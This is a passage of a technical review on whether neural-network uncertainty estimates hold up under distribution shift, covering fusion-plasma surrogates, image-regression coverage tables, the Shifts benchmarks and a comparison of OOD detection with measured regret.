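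The researchers also divided the test cases into four equal groups by the spread of a five-network ensemble. The mean error was 3.1 per second in the least uncertain quarter and 18.3 in the most uncertain. They do not say which machine these cases came from, but the cases cannot all have come from C-Mod. Its overall mean error of 5.4 would require a mean of about 0.1 in the two middle quarters, and the researchers report that error rose from each quarter to the next. With both machines included, the overall mean is 8.7, so the middle quarters would average 6.7, which is consistent with that rise. If the most uncertain quarter consists mainly of SPARC cases, the difference between machines again explains part of the gap in error.

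A separate experiment did test transfer. The researchers trained a model only on C-Mod and compared it with the joint model on SPARC cases whose main plasma parameters overlapped with C-Mod's. They flagged a case as OOD if its spread was more than twice the average on the validation data.

| Result on the same SPARC cases | Trained on C-Mod only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (per second) | 18.7 | 8.1 |
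| Mean ensemble spread (per second) | 24.3 | 7.6 |
| Cases flagged as OOD | 67% | 12% |

The researchers gave the same inputs to two models, unlike in the usual OOD test, so the higher spread cannot come from differences in the inputs. However, the C-Mod model had fewer training examples, which may account for some of the increase.

The spread was also about the right size on average. For Gaussian errors, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so a spread of 24.3 implies a mean error of about 19, close to the observed 18.7. This result is much better than the pendulum networks' result with strong gravity. But the test cases were chosen to resemble C-Mod in their main parameters, and the model still failed to flag a third of them.

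The joint model's intervals were less reliable at the edge of the SPARC data. Its 90% intervals contained the solver's answer in 89.2% of C-Mod cases and 86.8% of SPARC cases. In the SPARC cases with the most elongated plasma or unusually high pressure relative to the magnetic field, they contained it only 81.4% of the time, even though they were wider.

For an operator, the worst mistake is to miss a fast-growing instability. The joint model missed 5.8% of the SPARC cases with growth rates above 100 per second. Of these misses, 11% had a spread less than 1.8 times the validation average, so the model would have missed about 0.6% of all fast-growing cases without giving a clear warning. The researchers therefore advise against using the model as the only safety barrier.

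### Why methods diverge outside the training range

The four methods Haußmann and colleagues used to fit a curve gave similar error bars inside the training range, where the data leave little room for disagreement. Outside it, the error bars differed visibly because they depend on the assumptions built into each method.

For a Gaussian process, the kernel sets the behaviour. Suppose there is one training point with negligible noise, and the kernel is exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance between two inputs and ℓ the length scale. The standard deviation at distance r from the training point is

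√(1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²))

At a distance of 2 from the data, the standard deviation is 0.99 if ℓ is 1 but only 0.38 if ℓ is 5, even though the data are identical. Only the assumption about how quickly the curve can change is different. Far from the data, the standard deviation levels off at 1 for both values of ℓ, because the kernel also fixes that limit.

Conformal prediction sets the width of its intervals using errors on a separate calibration sample. In the simplest version, if 95% of those errors are smaller than 3, the 95% interval extends 3 above and below every prediction. Because the width never changes, this version would fail any OOD test. Other versions multiply the width by the network's own uncertainty estimate, so their intervals widen on unfamiliar inputs only if that estimate rises. Conformal prediction guarantees correct coverage only when the test data come from the same distribution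 as the calibration data, so the guarantee does not apply outside the training range.

The Bayesian network's error bars depend on its architecture, the prior over its weights and the approximation to the posterior. Haußmann and colleagues used the mean-field approximation, which can remove uncertainty in a gap in the training data.

The fourth method, a repulsive ensemble, penalizes its networks for producing similar outputs on batches of training data. The penalty's effect on other inputs is indirect and depends on how the networks extrapolate.

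A classification example from the same study shows that scores on ordinary data can reveal little about these differences. The data formed two interlocking crescents, one for each class, and the researchers removed the points in a central square from the training set. Mean-field inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had the same average calibration error, 0.032, and nearly the same Brier score. But mean-field inference treated the uncertainty in the missing square as aleatoric, as if more data could not reduce it, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo distinguished the lack of data from the overlap between the classes.

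### When the simulator's physics is wrong

The correct answers in these tests are only as accurate as the equations used to compute them. The pendulum formula is accurate only for small swings. A real pendulum swinging 30° to each side has a period about 1.7% longer than the formula gives, so the inferred g would be about 3.4% too low. Caldeira and Nord note that uncertainty should increase for large swings, but they could not test this because their simulation used the same formula at every angle. Likewise, the fusion study measures error against the solver, not against a real SPARC plasma, and its intervals leave out uncertainty about the solver.

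One way to study this problem is to change the physics in the simulator and use the results as the OOD set. *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that did this with maps of matter in the universe. Astronomers make such maps by measuring how matter bends the light from distant galaxies and slightly distorts their shapes. In the first phase, participants estimated two properties of the universe from each simulated map and gave a standard deviation for each estimate. In a later paper on the competition, Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) report that the leading entries' one-standard-deviation intervals contained the true value 65% to 72% of the time, close to the ideal 68%. All of these test maps came from the same simulator as the training maps.

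In the second phase, some test maps came from simulations with different physical assumptions, and participants had to identify them without knowing what had changed. The organisers first tried three simple methods, scoring them by the average fraction of altered maps they detected while wrongly flagging 0.1% to 5% of ordinary ones. A traditional statistic, the power spectrum, scored 0.214, an autoencoder 0.131 and a convolutional network 0.105. Random guessing would score 0.013.

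In the first phase, the convolutional network had estimated the two properties much better than the power spectrum. The organisers based detection on how poorly each map's summary fitted the simulations, not on the predictive standard deviation, so the comparison does not test whether the network's uncertainty rose. The network may have scored lower on detection because it reduced each map to estimates of the two properties, discarding other details that could have revealed the different physics.

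## Image regression under synthetic and real shifts

If an image's correct answer is still known after a shift, researchers can measure a model's errors as well as its uncertainty. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) did this for classifiers in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five severities each, whereas the 2017 experiments used a single OOD set. A blurred photograph of a dog still has the correct label "dog", so they could check calibration at every severity.

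As severity increased, every method became less accurate and worse calibrated. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw outputs by a constant chosen on ordinary validation data. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Across all the distorted versions of CIFAR-10, its lower quartile was 0.022 with temperature scaling and 0.031 with an ensemble of ten networks, but its upper quartile was 0.180 with temperature scaling and 0.110 with the ensemble. On advertising-click data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score under shift than no recalibration. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on ordinary test data does not usually carry over to shifted data.

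Uncertainty tended to rise with the size of the shift. In an experiment with newsgroup posts, most methods had the highest entropy on unrelated text and the lowest on ordinary posts. Only the ensembles were consistently more uncertain about posts on unseen topics than about ordinary ones.

### Twelve image datasets

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) ran a similar study for regression in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* They assembled 12 datasets of 64 × 64-pixel images, with one number to predict from each image.

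Six of the datasets are synthetic. In Cells, the network counts the cells in a simulated microscope image, which contains between 1 and 200. In ChairAngle, it estimates the angle of a computer-generated chair, between 0° and 90°. These two have no shift and serve as baselines. The other four restrict the training and validation images to part of the range, while the test images cover all of it:

- Cells-Tails trains on images with roughly 50 to 150 cells.
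- Cells-Gap trains on images with fewer than 50 or more than 150 cells.
- ChairAngle-Tails trains on angles between 15° and 75°.
- ChairAngle-Gap trains on angles below 30° or above 60°.

These datasets hold out a range of target values, rather than a range of one input feature as in the tabular gap splits, so the network has to predict values it never saw in training.

The other six datasets contain real images. For most of them, the researchers looked for a change that a deployed model could meet, such as a new region or a new hospital:

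- AssetWealth predicts a wealth index from satellite images, with different African countries in training and testing.
- VentricularVolume predicts the volume of the heart's left ventricle from ultrasound. Training uses images from the end of a contraction, when the ventricle is small, and testing uses images from just before one, when it is large.
- BrainTumourPixels predicts the area of a tumour in a slice of a brain scan. The researchers split the scans at random, so the shift is slight.
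- SkinLesionPixels predicts the area of a skin lesion, with Austrian images in training and Australian ones in testing.
- HistologyNucleiPixels predicts the area of cell nuclei in stained tissue. The test images come from a different institution, which prepares and stains its samples differently.
- AerialBuildingPixels predicts the area of buildings in aerial photographs. Training uses Austin and Chicago, and testing uses a rural part of Austria.

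### Five methods with calibrated intervals

All the methods use the same network design, and each gives a 90% prediction interval for every image:

- Conformal prediction, in the fixed-width version described earlier, uses one network trained on squared error.
- The spread-only ensemble trains five networks on squared error and extends 1.64 times their spread in each direction.
- The single Gaussian network predicts a mean and a variance.
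- The deep ensemble combines five such Gaussian networks, as in the 2017 paper.
- Quantile regression trains a network to output the 5% and 95% quantiles directly. For the 95% quantile, the loss charges 19 times as much for each unit by which the outcome lies above the estimate as for each unit below it.

The researchers then adjusted every interval on the validation images. For each image, they measured how far the true value lay outside the interval, counting distances inside it as negative. They took the 90th percentile of these distances and moved both ends of every interval outwards by that amount, or inwards if it was negative. This made coverage on the validation images 90% for every method.

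This adjustment adds the same amount to every interval, which can make the relative rise in uncertainty smaller. Suppose an interval extends 4 in each direction on ordinary images and the adjustment adds 3 on each side. If the original interval triples to 12 on a shifted image, the adjusted one only about doubles, from 7 to 15.

### Coverage on the test images

The table shows the percentage of test images whose interval contained the true value. A perfect result would be 90.

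| Dataset | Conformal prediction | Spread-only ensemble | Single Gaussian network | Deep ensemble | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells (no shift) | 91.2 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Cells-Tails | 55.4 | 50.1 | 54.4 | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| Cells-Gap | 64.0 | 67.7 | 66.0 | 70.7 | 64.5 |
| ChairAngle (no shift) | 90.5 | 91.0 | 90.2 | 91.0 | 90.6 |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 61.6 | 61.2 | 62.3 | 61.7 | 66.1 |
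| ChairAngle-Gap | 66.0 | 75.0 | 69.4 | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| AssetWealth | 87.1 | 87.3 | 84.5 | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| VentricularVolume | 60.3 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 71.1 |
| BrainTumourPixels | 88.6 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| SkinLesionPixels | 70.8 | 74.2 | 79.7 | 82.3 | 72.0 |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | 84.1 | 81.3 | 58.9 | 54.9 | 68.4 |
| AerialBuildingPixels | 63.8 | 77.2 | 69.9 | 81.2 | 76.3 |

Every method was well calibrated on the two baselines, but no method reached 90% coverage on any other dataset. Results for 80% and 95% intervals were similar. Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee does not apply under a shift, and Gustafsson and colleagues warn that the guarantee can create a false sense of security.

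The coverage figures for the synthetic shifts overstate how well the intervals work on shifted images, because many of the test images come from the training distribution. In ChairAngle-Tails, about two thirds of the test angles lie in the training range. If 90% of the intervals for those images contain the true angle, they contribute 60 percentage points to the total coverage. The deep ensemble's total was 61.7%, so by this estimate its intervals contained the true angle for only about 5% of the images outside the training range. The same calculation gives about 27% for Cells-Tails, 39% for ChairAngle-Gap and 51% for Cells-Gap. The gaps were easier than the tails, perhaps because a network can interpolate across a gap.

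The researchers measured interval widths only on the validation images, so the widths do not directly show how much the intervals grew under a shift. On VentricularVolume, the deep ensemble's intervals were narrower than conformal prediction's on the validation images (40.0 against 47.5 millilitres), but they contained the true volume more often on the test images. This suggests that either the ensemble's intervals widened on the test images or its predictions lost less accuracy there.

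On HistologyNucleiPixels, the deep ensemble's validation intervals were wider on average than conformal prediction's (1,109 against 994 pixels), but its test coverage was 29 percentage points lower. Conformal prediction had the best coverage even though its intervals cannot widen on shifted inputs. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain why the other methods did so badly.

### Whether uncertainty rises, where it rises, and whether it rises enough

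A good result on an OOD test can hide differences that matter to a user. A model's uncertainty may rise on shifted inputs overall but not on the ones where its error grew, or it may rise on those inputs but by too little to account for the error.

Readers can check these separately using the study's rejection experiments. In one, the deep ensemble gave no answer when its spread exceeded a threshold, which the researchers set so that 95% of validation images fell below it. If the spread did not change under a shift, about 5% of test images would be above the threshold, as they were on both baselines. A larger share means the spread rose on at least some images, so the share above the threshold works as a simple OOD test.

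| Dataset | Images above the threshold | Coverage, all images | Coverage after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | 25.5% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Cells-Gap | 8.5% | 70.7% | 68.3% |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 22.8% | 61.7% | 75.2% |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 22.9% | 73.1% | 79.5% |
| AssetWealth | 13.2% | 86.6% | 85.0% |
| VentricularVolume | 31.4% | 79.6% | 76.3% |
| BrainTumourPixels | 2.5% | 86.8% | 87.7% |
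| SkinLesionPixels | 21.8% | 82.3% | 81.9% |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | 4.6% | 54.9% | 55.5% |
| AerialBuildingPixels | 42.8% | 81.2% | 83.8% |

The ensemble's spread rose on eight of the ten datasets, but coverage was below 90% on all of them. The contrast was greatest on ChairAngle-Tails, where a spread threshold that flagged about 5% of in-range images would also flag about 59% of images outside the range. The ensemble was therefore clearly more uncertain about unfamiliar angles, but its intervals still missed the true angle for about 95% of those images.

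On HistologyNucleiPixels, the spread did not rise even though nearly half of the intervals missed the true value. The single Gaussian network did worse. Its predicted variance exceeded the corresponding threshold on only 0.1% of the test images, so high variances were rarer at the new institution than on familiar images.

Rejecting uncertain images should raise coverage if the intervals fail mainly on those images. On VentricularVolume, rejection lowered coverage from 79.6% to 76.3%, which implies coverage of about 87% on the rejected images. The widest intervals mostly contained the true value, and misses were more common on images where the networks agreed. The networks would still have passed an OOD test, because the spread of their predictions rose on this dataset.

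Coverage is only indirect evidence of which images have large errors, because a wide interval can contain the true value even when the prediction is far off. A direct check compares uncertainty with error for each image, as the Shifts benchmarks discussed below do for tabular data.

### Rejection by unfamiliar features

Gustafsson and colleagues also tried a rejection rule that ignores the predicted uncertainty. They fitted a mixture of four Gaussians to the 512 features that the network computes from each training image before its final layers. The model then gave no answer for images whose features had low density under the mixture, again with a threshold that accepted 95% of validation images. The table shows the results for the single Gaussian network.

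| Dataset | Coverage, all images | Coverage after rejection | Images answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | 54% | 89% | 54% |
| Cells-Gap | 66% | 89% | 49% |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 62% | 90% | 66% |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 69% | 91% | 65% |
| VentricularVolume | 73% | 75% | 71% |
| SkinLesionPixels | 80% | 82% | 85% |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | 59% | 60% | 91% |
| AerialBuildingPixels | 70% | 77% | 65% |

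This rule almost completely restored coverage on the synthetic datasets but barely helped on the real ones. A researcher who had tested it only on cells and chairs would have overestimated its reliability on real data. Gustafsson and colleagues do not know why the results differ, but they suggest that real images may need better density models.

The makeup of the test sets may explain part of the difference. Each synthetic test set mixes ordinary images with shifted ones, so a detector that rejects the shifted images leaves only images that the model handles well. In VentricularVolume, every test image is shifted because it shows a heart just before contraction. A perfect detector would therefore reject all of them, and any image that a weaker detector accepts is still shifted.

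Coverage fell under the real shifts, as it had under the synthetic ones, but the synthetic results were a poor guide to which method would do best. Quantile regression had the highest coverage on ChairAngle-Tails but never on a real dataset, and the deep ensemble was best on three real datasets and worst on two.

It is also hard to judge in advance how strong a real shift will be. The researchers tested the aerial model on Vienna and a county in Washington State, both of which they thought might differ less from Austin and Chicago than rural Austria does, but found no clear trend in coverage. The increase in average prediction error from validation to test images was a better guide. Coverage was generally worse where this increase was larger, with HistologyNucleiPixels as the main exception. However, measuring the increase requires labels from the new setting.

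### The Shifts benchmarks

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should judge uncertainty by how well it matches error, and not only by whether it separates shifted inputs from ordinary ones. A model can be accurate on a shifted input, in which case low uncertainty is correct. It can also do badly on a rare input from the training distribution, where its uncertainty should be high.

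Their measure is the area under the error-retention curve, where smaller is better. The curve starts at the model's average error over a test set that mixes ordinary and shifted inputs. One then replaces the predictions with the true values, starting with the most uncertain, and records the average error after each step. Suppose four predictions have squared errors of 16, 4, 1 and 1, an average of 5.5. If the most uncertain prediction has the error of 16, the first replacement lowers the average to 1.5. If it has an error of 1, the average falls only to 5.25.

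One task is to predict air temperature from weather measurements and forecasts. The training data run from September 2018 to April 2019 and cover tropical, dry and mild climates. The shifted test data come from snowy and polar climates between May and July 2019. With an ensemble of ten models, the typical error rose from 1.52 °C on ordinary test data to 2.37 °C on shifted data. These models were gradient-boosted decision trees, so the results are not direct evidence about neural networks.

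The area under the retention curve shrinks if the predictions improve or if the uncertainty ranks them better. Like AUROC, it does not measure the size of the uncertainty. Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, therefore added measures of size for the same weather task. One is the ratio of the typical error to the typical predicted standard deviation, which should be close to 1. Another is Levi and colleagues' ENCE, which averages the gap between the two across groups of cases, as a fraction of the predicted standard deviation. ENCE was 1.08 for the ensemble and 3.55 for a single model. A standard deviation that is too large can produce a gap of at most 1, so in some groups the ensemble's typical error was more than twice the predicted standard deviation.

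*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) directly compares synthetic and real data. The task is to predict a cargo ship's engine power from its speed, its load and the weather. The shifted data come from later dates and stronger winds. A second version of the dataset has the same inputs, but the power is calculated with a physics model. The researchers also created a "generalisation set" by drawing each input independently and calculating the power with the same model. The table gives the typical error of ensembles, in kilowatts.

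| Ensemble of | Physics model, ordinary | Physics model, shifted | Generalisation set | Real power, ordinary | Real power, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1,076 | 1,099 | 1,427 | 1,264 | 1,928 |
| Variational networks | 1,069 | 1,104 | 1,446 | 1,243 | 1,895 |
| Symbolic models | 1,117 | 1,133 | 1,204 | 1,393 | 2,341 |

For the ordinary neural networks, the same change in inputs raised the error by 2% when the power values came from the physics model and by 53% when they were real. The physics model uses only the recorded inputs, but on a real ship, marine growth on the hull and drifting sensors also change how those inputs relate to power.

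The synthetic data were still informative in that models with a smaller area under the retention curve on the synthetic version also tended to have a smaller one on the real version. The generalisation set was more misleading, because the symbolic models had the lowest error on it and the highest on real data.

On that set, the neural networks had a slightly smaller area under the retention curve than the symbolic models, even though their typical error was 19% larger. The networks' uncertainty must therefore have ranked their errors better.

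### Regression under real shifts in 2026

Recent work shows that uncertainty rises under shift, but not that it rises enough. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports that epistemic uncertainty increased sharply under a shift in California housing data, with the largest increase for a deep ensemble. Ensembles still do well in OOD tests like this one.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (October 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on size. It compares 12 methods on seven tabular datasets at three levels of shift. The first level is an ordinary random split. At the second, the shifted data cluster at one end of a variable such as temperature but still overlap with the training data. The third is a hard shift, such as concrete older than any in training, an unseen engine fault, or an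 air-quality sensor's first winter. The table shows the average coverage of 95% intervals for five of the methods. Interval width is given as a share of the full range of outcomes.

| Method | Random split | Overlapping shift | Hard shift | Width under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Variational network | 96% | 90% | 54% | 0.29 |
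| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Conformal prediction, fixed width | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |

Under the hard shift, the deep ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, but they were too narrow overall. Multiplying every width by a suitable factor might restore the coverage without changing the intervals' order by width. Finding that factor would require labelled data from the new conditions, and the researchers did not test whether a factor fitted on the original data would work.

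High coverage can also come from intervals too wide to be useful. On the naval data, a Gaussian process with a standard kernel covered every hard-shift outcome, but its intervals were twice as wide as the full range of outcomes. Choosing the kernel by its performance on the original data reduced hard-shift coverage to 80% on the naval data but raised it from 8% to 48% on the building-energy data. Across methods and datasets, improvements from tuning on the original data were almost uncorrelated (0.04) with improvements under the hard shift.

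One method, weighted conformal prediction, gives the most weight to calibration cases that resemble the new input, and returns no finite interval when there are too few of them. On the five datasets where the hard shift went beyond the training range, it returned no finite interval for 98% of the points. On the concrete data, it returned finite intervals for only 3% of the points, and a third of those did not contain the true value.

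Ensemble members can also share an error without any deliberate shift. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), ten networks predicted how a car's bumper beam deforms. On five held-out simulations, their 95% bands contained the correct position only 42% of the time on average, because the networks' predictions were close together and shared the same bias. One network had trained badly and was more than twice as inaccurate as the others. Its predictions differed enough to widen the band on three of the simulations, which raised coverage there to between 65% and 67%.

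The air-quality data in the October benchmark come from a real deployment. The researchers trained models to estimate carbon monoxide from low-cost sensor readings, using data from March to November 2004, and tested them on the following winter. For each input variable, at most 1.6% of the winter readings lay outside the training range, but colder weather and ageing sensors had changed the relationship between the readings and the gas. A model calculates its uncertainty from the readings alone, so little in its input indicated this change. From December to March, the deep ensemble's 95% intervals contained 77% to 84% of the true values each month, compared with at least 93% on held-out hours from before December.

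## Comparing the test with measured regret

Paplhám and colleagues tested the common assumption that a rise in uncertainty on OOD inputs is evidence of good epistemic uncertainty. They measured regret, the part of a model's expected error that the best possible predictor would avoid. Some methods that detected OOD images well were mediocre at identifying the images with the most regret, and some of the weakest OOD detectors were among the best at it.

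### Regret and the variance of the means

The regret at an input is the model's expected loss there minus the expected loss of a predictor that knows the true distribution of outcomes. With squared loss, let μ* be the true mean outcome at the input, σ*² the variance of the noise, and μ̄ the model's prediction. Then

E[(y − μ̄)²] = σ*² + (μ* − μ̄)²

The cross term disappears because the noise averages to zero. Even the best predictor has an expected squared error of σ*², so the regret is (μ* − μ̄)². Suppose houses of a certain kind sell for $300,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $40,000, and the model predicts $310,000. The regret is $10,000 squared, which is about 6% of the expected squared error, and the rest of the error comes from noise.

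A model cannot calculate its own regret, because it does not know μ*. A Bayesian model can average over the values it considers plausible. If parameters θ give a mean of μ_θ, and the model predicts the average of these means, then

expected regret = E[(μ_θ − μ̄)²] = variance of μ_θ

This is the variance of the means from the first section. In that section's example, five networks predicted 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 for a shifted input. The average is 12 and the variance is 18. If the true mean is equally likely to be any of the five predictions, the regret of predicting 12 is 36, 9, 0, 9 or 36, which also averages 18.

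But if the true mean is 30, the regret is 324. The variance equals the expected regret only if the truth is distributed like another draw from the plausible models. This condition failed for the pendulum networks under strong gravity, where their spread was far smaller than their error.

### Measuring regret with repeated labels

Most regression datasets record only one outcome per input. A house, for example, sells only once at a given time. A large error could therefore come from regret or from noise. Repeated outcomes separate the two. If an input has two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, the product (y₁ − μ̄)(y₂ − μ̄) equals the regret on average, because the independent noise terms average to zero.

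Paplhám and colleagues used images that many people had labelled. They used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They also used eight smaller datasets, with subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL, in which several people guess the age of each face. They treated the distribution of these labels as the true distribution, which it only approximates. If 90% of all people would call an image a cat, the share in a sample of fifty typically differs from 90% by about four percentage points.

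They scored each method by how well its epistemic uncertainty ordered the images by regret. They accepted the least uncertain image, then the two least uncertain, and so on, and calculated the average regret of the accepted images at each step. The mean of these averages is the area under the regret–coverage curve. They rescaled this area so that the best possible order scores 0 and a random order scores 1 on average.

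For example, suppose three images have a regret of 0 and a fourth has a regret of 1.2. If the model is most uncertain about the fourth image, the four averages are 0, 0, 0 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.075. If that image is only the second most uncertain, the averages are 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.175. A random order has an expected mean of 0.3, so the rescaled score in the second case is (0.175 − 0.075)/(0.3 − 0.075), or 0.44.

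### The best score for OOD detection

The best score for identifying regret is the regret itself. The best score for OOD detection is the ratio of two densities:

p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

Here p_ood is the density of OOD inputs and p_id the density of ordinary ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to decide between two distributions, a detector with a limit on false alarms should flag the inputs where p_ood/p_id is highest. Flagging an input adds false alarms in proportion to p_id and catches OOD inputs in proportion to p_ood, so these inputs give the most detections for a given number of false alarms.

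The two scores can give different orders. Suppose there are three groups of inputs:

| Group | Share of ordinary inputs | Share of OOD inputs | Density ratio | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 0.17 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 1 | 4 |
| C | 10% | 60% | 6 | 1 |

If the detector may wrongly flag 10% of ordinary inputs, it can flag all of group C and catch 60% of the OOD inputs. Flagging a third of group B instead would produce the same false positive rate but catch only 10% of the OOD inputs. Over all thresholds, the density ratio has an AUROC of 0.83, the highest possible here. A model whose uncertainty exactly matched its regret would rank group B above group C and have an AUROC of only 0.68, so it would score worse on an OOD test despite its accurate uncertainty.

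The density ratio does not involve the outcome, so it would be the same for a model that predicts a house's price and one that predicts its age, even if only one of them extrapolates well. It also does not change when more training data is drawn from the same distribution, whereas regret does. When Paplhám and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on randomly chosen images, its mean regret under the log loss fell from 2.19 with 2,000 labels to 0.59 with 10,000.

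### A one-dimensional example

Real experiments can't show whether two tasks disagree because their ideal scores differ or because the models estimate those scores badly. Paplhám and colleagues therefore constructed a regression problem in which they knew every quantity. The inputs lie between 0.01 and 1, and three regions matter:

- On the left, the true curve oscillates fast and there is little noise.
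- Around 0.4, the training density drops to 2% of what it would otherwise be.
- On the right, the noise is large. Its variance is 4x⁴ + 0.001, so its standard deviation is about 0.04 at x = 0.1 and 2 at x = 1.

They fitted a Bayesian linear regression to 50 points. Its features can represent the true curve exactly, so any regret comes from limited data and the prior, not from an unsuitable model. They then spread test inputs evenly over the whole range, treated these as the OOD distribution, and, for each ideal score, selected the 20% of inputs that scored highest.

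The density ratio selected inputs where training data were sparse, while regret selected inputs where the fitted curve was wrong. A third score, the total expected error, selected the noisy region on the right. This score is ideal for selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when its expected error is large.

The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the size of two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union. The index was at most 0.35 between the regret and OOD selections. Each selection contains 20% of the inputs, so the two shared at most about half of their inputs.

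Regret depends partly on luck. It is 0 wherever the fitted curve happens to cross the true one, even if the model had no data there and its uncertainty should be high. A Bayesian model computes expected regret, so even a perfect one could not reproduce the regret selection exactly.

### Fourteen methods under four tasks

The main experiment compared fourteen methods on CIFAR-10. Seven have come up before: deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout at two rates, BatchEnsemble, mean-field variational inference, evidential networks, and the Laplace approximation, here applied only to the last layer. The other seven are:

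- DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of units
- SubEnsemble, which ensembles only the last part of a network
- SWAG, which draws weights from a Gaussian fitted to snapshots of one network during training
- SNGP, which replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process
- DDU, which measures how densely the training images surround a new image in the network's internal features
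- PostNet and NatPN, which use a similar density to set how concentrated a distribution over class probabilities should be

The near-OOD images came from CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other categories. The far-OOD images were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The table also includes active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines which images people label next. The active learning score is the average accuracy of the retrained networks. Ranks are in brackets, and a lower regret score is better.

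| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Active learning | Regret score (log loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.861 (5) | 0.891 (6) | 0.807 (3) | 0.153 (1) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11) | 0.836 (12) | 0.798 (4) | 0.246 (2) |
| SNGP | 0.816 (12) | 0.852 (11) | 0.731 (10) | 0.370 (3) |
| Mean-field inference | 0.831 (9) | 0.816 (13) | 0.623 (14) | 0.375 (4) |
| DDU | 0.899 (2) | 0.935 (1) | 0.673 (13) | 0.438 (5) |
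| BatchEnsemble | 0.875 (3) | 0.905 (4) | 0.815 (2) | 0.457 (6) |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.872 (4) | 0.907 (3) | 0.775 (8) | 0.476 (7) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 (1) | 0.929 (2) | 0.831 (1) | 0.478 (8) |
| SubEnsemble | 0.815 (13) | 0.863 (10) | 0.772 (9) | 0.503 (9) |
| Dropout, 10% | 0.834 (8) | 0.874 (8) | 0.786 (5) | 0.540 (10) |
| DropConnect, 50% | 0.827 (10) | 0.872 (9) | 0.777 (7) | 0.552 (11) |
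| Dropout, 50% | 0.837 (7) | 0.893 (5) | 0.777 (6) | 0.557 (12) |
| PostNet | 0.837 (6) | 0.888 (7) | 0.708 (12) | 0.576 (13) |
| NatPN | 0.256 (14) | 0.219 (14) | 0.725 (11) | 1.858 (14) |

The deep ensemble was the best near-OOD detector but ranked eighth at identifying regret. SWAG and SNGP were second and third on regret but near the bottom on both OOD tasks. The rank correlation between OOD detection and the regret task was 0.18 for near OOD and 0.04 for far OOD. These small positive correlations come from NatPN, which ranked last on all three tasks, and without it they fall to −0.03 and −0.20.

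Fourteen methods are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If they were a random sample of methods, the observed correlation of 0.18 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.65. The individual reversals are more reliable, because the regret rankings from different random seeds had an average correlation of 0.93.

The regret score measures only the order of the images. The evidential network ranked first on this score, but its overall regret was so large that it ranked last on the area before rescaling, with 0.81 against 0.14 for the deep ensemble. Its first place is therefore no reason for a user who wants small errors to choose it.

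Regret also depends on the choice of loss. Suppose 90% of people call an image a cat and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55. The regret is 0.29 under the log loss and 0.245 under the Brier loss. If the loss only counts wrong answers, the regret is 0, because "cat" is still the model's top choice. Under the Brier loss, which is the closest of the three to the squared error used in regression, the evidential network fell from first to thirteenth and the deep ensemble rose from eighth to fourth.

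The regret rankings under different losses had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44 with each other and 0.04 to 0.53 with the OOD rankings. Changing the loss can therefore alter the ranking about as much as changing the task, so regret does not give a single ranking for OOD detection to match.

The median correlation between the regret and OOD rankings was 0.21 on the eight smaller datasets, after the researchers excluded three with unstable regret rankings. On APPA-REAL, it was 0.64 for near OOD and 0.47 for far OOD. APPA-REAL is the dataset closest to a regression task, because the model predicts an age and the loss is the absolute error. The evidence against using OOD tests for regression is therefore weaker than the CIFAR-10 results suggest.

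APPA-REAL also shows that a model's uncertainty may reflect the density ratio only weakly. The near-OOD images were faces of drawings, dolls, statues and animals. The methods' AUROC ranged from 0.480 to 0.675, but a simple classifier trained to tell the two sets apart reached 0.983 using the same features. That classifier also separated APPA-REAL from ordinary face photographs from another collection, with an AUROC of 0.936. These photographs differ in style, but one can still estimate the ages of the people in them, so the ages are not necessarily hard to predict just because the photographs are easy to detect.

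The ideal score for active learning is different again, because labelling an image helps if it improves predictions for many other images, and labelling one with large regret may not do that. On the smaller datasets, choosing images by their true regret worked about as well as choosing them at random, or worse.

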